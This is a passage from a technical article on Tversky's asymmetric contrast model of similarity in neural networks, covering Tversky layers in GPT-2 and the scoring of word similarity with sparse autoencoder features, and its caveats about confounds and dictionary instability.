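| From scratch | 61.3 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 65.2 |

The frozen condition is the most relevant to interpretability because it changes how the network compares vectors without changing the vectors themselves. In 2025 it produced the headline result, a relative gain of 24.7%, but the final abstract of *Tversky Neural Networks* leads with the gain for networks trained from scratch. The revised frozen and fine-tuned figures need some caution because they come from an automated summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, though the summary's other figures match the researchers' poster. If the revised figures are right, the Tversky layer is no better at using vectors that a network has already learned, and it helps mainly when the rest of the network can adapt to it.

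For text, the researchers used GPT-2 and the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of about a million words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the "tied" models, the same vectors represent tokens in the input and in the output layer. These are the 2025 results:

| Training | Linear | Best Tversky version | Change in parameters |
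|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, tied | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |
| From scratch, untied | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, untied | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, tied | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |

An ordinary linear model had the lowest perplexity in the table. Doumbouya and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because its output layer kept GPT-2's pretrained token vectors, while the Tversky features started from random values. The revised figures for the tied model trained from scratch are 113 and 104, a similar gain.

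The smaller number of parameters makes the results of training from scratch harder to interpret. The researchers describe replacing the output projections of GPT-2's attention blocks, but those contain only about 7 million parameters, and the tied model has 43 million fewer than GPT-2. The published counts exactly match a model in which one Tversky layer replaces the whole feed-forward network in each of the 12 blocks. Those networks make up almost half of GPT-2. A model with 124 million parameters can easily memorize a corpus this small, so shrinking it might have improved the results regardless of which layer replaced the feed-forward networks.

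The researchers' other versions support this explanation. When they trained a tied model from scratch and replaced only the output layer, the best perplexity was 145.52, worse than the linear model's 136.04. The gain appeared only in versions that also replaced layers inside the blocks. A fair comparison would need a GPT-2 with linear layers and equally small blocks. The researchers also compared the best of roughly 200 Tversky versions with a single figure for the linear model. Selection alone does not explain the gain, however, because more than 20 versions beat that figure.

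As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication on a large model. The PyPI package *Tversky Neural Networks (TNN)*, one programmer's reimplementation, reached 98.88% accuracy on handwritten digits but includes no result for a linear layer. Its author still lists GPT-2 and NABirds as work to be done. Another PyPI package, *Tversky Neural Network*, provides code without results.

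### Psychological plausibility or added non-linearity

Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that a network compares things as people do. Suppose that the layer multiplies strengths to measure shared features and ignores shared features when measuring differences, the rules that Doumbouya and colleagues used for the birds. The score of input x for prototype p is then

Σ cₖ max(0, x·fₖ) − β × (total strength of p's features that x lacks)

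where cₖ is θ(p·fₖ) if the prototype contains feature k, and −α if it does not. The sum is an ordinary two-layer neural network with restricted weights in the second layer. To find out whether Tversky's theory contributes anything, researchers would have to compare the layer with an ordinary non-linear layer that has the same number of features. They could also force α and β to be equal. If accuracy stayed the same, the asymmetry would not be what helps.

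Doumbouya and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that is closer to psychology. In a network trained on the birds, α ended up larger than β, as Tversky assumed for people. But the two weights can be compared only if something fixes the lengths of the vectors. Suppose α and β are both 0.3. Doubling every prototype vector doubles the shared total and the prototype's distinctive total, but leaves the input's distinctive total unchanged. Halving θ and β then restores every score, so the network behaves as before even though α is now twice as large as β.

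The network also compares inputs and prototypes in only one order. The researchers trained it on species labels and did not test it on human similarity judgments, so they had no human asymmetry to compare with the network's.

There is some evidence that the layer is easier to interpret. The researchers displayed the prototypes of a digit classifier as images, and the Tversky prototypes looked like strokes of handwriting, while those of a linear layer looked like texture. However, the linear layer was the last of three and the Tversky layer was the only one in its network, so the difference in depth could explain the result. A more distinctive advantage is that people can do set operations on words. On the researchers' poster, the features that "like" has and "love" lacks lead to words such as "alike", "akin" and "resembling", which relate to one sense of "like". The features that both words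 have lead to "adore", but also to word fragments such as "incent" and "trave".

### Features that are still directions

Tversky networks use the same kind of linear features that interpretability researchers look for. Each feature vector works as a linear probe with its threshold at zero, so an object, which is also a vector, has a feature when its dot product with the feature vector is positive. The design therefore still depends on the assumption that linear probes can detect features, and drops only the assumption that an angle or a dot product measures similarity.

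Contrast scores are also unaffected by the invertible matrices that can change cosines without changing a model's outputs. Every feature keeps its strength in every object as long as the feature vectors change to match, so researchers no longer have to choose an inner product.

Anyone who compares objects as sets of features has to choose the features and their scales. Doubling the length of one feature vector makes that feature more salient in every object, and adding a feature can create a difference between objects that had none. In a network with Tversky layers, training determines both the features and their scales. For an existing language model, an obvious source of features is a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder already gives each feature either a positive strength or zero.

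### The contrast model with sparse autoencoder features

Suppose that a sparse autoencoder gives these activations for two words:

| Feature | "clinic" | "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 3 | 4 |
| Building | 2 | 2 |
| Outpatient visits | 1 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0 | 3 |
| Emergencies | 0 | 2 |

Count the smaller of the two activations as shared, and whatever is left over as distinctive. The shared total is 3 + 2 = 5. "Clinic" has 1 left over, and "hospital" has 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

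- The similarity of a clinic to a hospital is 5 − 0.5×1 − 0.2×6 = 3.3.
- The similarity of a hospital to a clinic is 5 − 0.5×6 − 0.2×1 = 1.8.

The cosine between the two lists of activations is 0.74 in either order.

This is similarity plus bias again, with each word's total activation serving as its prominence. The totals are 6 for "clinic" and 11 for "hospital", so the two scores differ by (α − β) times the difference between the totals, or 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

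Total activation may not track prominence. A sparse autoencoder's training usually penalizes this total, so a different penalty could change the asymmetry even if the language model stayed the same. Some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active for every token. If researchers counted the active features in one of these, the two words would always have the same number of distinctive features, and the asymmetry would disappear.

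Researchers could run a simple test with Tversky's country pairs by checking whether the countries that people consider more prominent have higher total activations, and whether the resulting scores predict the direction of the asymmetry in human ratings better than chance. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of asymmetric contrast scores from a sparse autoencoder with human judgments.

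### Feature overlap and human typicality

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a symmetric relative of the contrast model. They put words such as "hawk" and "penguin" into the sentence "This is a …", recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the word, and divided the number of features that two words shared by the number active for either. This measure, called the Jaccard index, is a special case of another formula from Tversky's paper, the ratio model:

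f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

Setting α and β to 1 and counting every feature equally gives the Jaccard index.

The human data came from classic studies of typicality, in which people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In Gemma 3 270M, the overlap between a category's features and those of its members had almost no correlation with typicality for most categories. Grouping words by overlap matched human categories no better than grouping them by cosines did. Overlap agreed more closely with the cosines between the same model's activations than with human judgments.

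This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that readable features would reproduce human judgments of similarity, but it is only weak evidence against Tversky's comparison rule. Cosines also failed to predict typicality, so the activations of such a small model may lack the information. The Jaccard index also treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one, whereas weighting the features improved the predictions in Tversky's study of vehicles. Bolik and colleagues could use the same recorded activations to test a weighted version of Tversky's rule with unequal α and β.

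In their second experiment, Bolik and colleagues tested whether the active features behave like a set of properties. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences of up to five adjectives followed by a noun, and counted how many of the noun's original features switched off. They report a substantial mismatch between how much the concept changes for people and how much the active set changes. In artificial data with known features, however, sufficiently large sparse autoencoders kept the old features when new ones appeared.

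A sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active features must drop an old feature for each one it adds. Other sparse autoencoders may also lose features, because the language model may represent a noun differently after an adjective. In either case, under the contrast model, a shovel and a yellow shovel would each have features the other lacks, whereas people would say that only the yellow one has something extra.

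### When the dictionary changes

Contrast scores also depend on how the dictionary divides concepts into features. In a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several narrower ones. Suppose "medical care" splits into hospital care, which only "hospital" activates, and outpatient care, which only "clinic" activates, with the same strengths as before. The shared total falls from 5 to 2, and the two scores fall from 3.3 and 1.8 to −1.8 and −3.3. The words now seem much less alike, although the language model has not changed. The gap between the two directions is still 1.5, because each word's total feature strength is the same as before.

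A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature also comes to represent what a broad one does, and the broad one then fails to activate where it should. If a feature for surgery also came to represent the fact that hospitals are buildings, the "building" feature might not activate for "hospital" and would then count as distinctive of "clinic". Training can encourage absorption because using one feature instead of two makes the activation sparser. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a hierarchical design reduces both absorption and redundant features.

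Redundant features distort the scores because the same property is counted more than once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) grouped the features of image models into hierarchies. For CLIP, an image model trained with captions, about 1,700 features had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with another feature in the same group. This means the two features were active together in more than half of the cases where either was active. Some of these features may represent distinct properties that often occur together, which are hard to tell apart from duplicates automatically.

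Studies that compare dictionaries suggest that such problems are common:

- *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2. In the larger one, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one. The smaller dictionary also reconstructed activations less accurately where those features were active, so they contain information that it missed.
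- *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting points.
- *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that 68% of the features in one dictionary for the small model Pythia-70M had no match in another, judging by when they were active. Rare features inflate this figure, because two features that seldom activate can easily fail to overlap.

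Two dictionaries with different features could still produce similar contrast scores, since each score compares two words within one dictionary. Researchers can check this by comparing how several dictionaries rank the same word pairs by score. They also need to keep the prompt constant. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing the text around a prompt altered the set of active features more than small edits within it did.

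### Selecting features for the task

Even a stable dictionary would leave out a step in Tversky's theory. He assumed that people know a great deal about any object and select a short list of features relevant to the task before comparing. The contrast model describes only the comparison. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is fixed in advance, and the features active for a word reflect what the model encodes at that token, which may not be what a person would consider when judging similarity.

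With named features, a researcher could explicitly weight each feature by how well it divides the list of items being compared. If the list is "clinic", "hospital" and "school", medical care is useful for sorting the items. If "ambulance" replaces "school", all three items involve medical care, and being a building becomes useful instead. The researcher could then check whether the weighted scores predict how human ratings change from one list to the other. This would turn Tversky's diagnosticity principle into a numerical prediction, which most spatial models have not provided.

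*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) conditions the comparison of two documents on a third, then applies a symmetric function to what is left. Swapping the reference document with the conditioning document changes the result, and there is no α or β to fit. Tversky's asymmetry instead comes from swapping the two items being compared, without a third item.

The reweighted dot product of Born and colleagues also adjusts the comparison to context, but without a dictionary. Their method avoids splitting and absorption, but its weights apply to unnamed directions. With a dictionary, a researcher can see that "building" gained weight when "ambulance" was added to the list, and can ask people whether they had that in mind.
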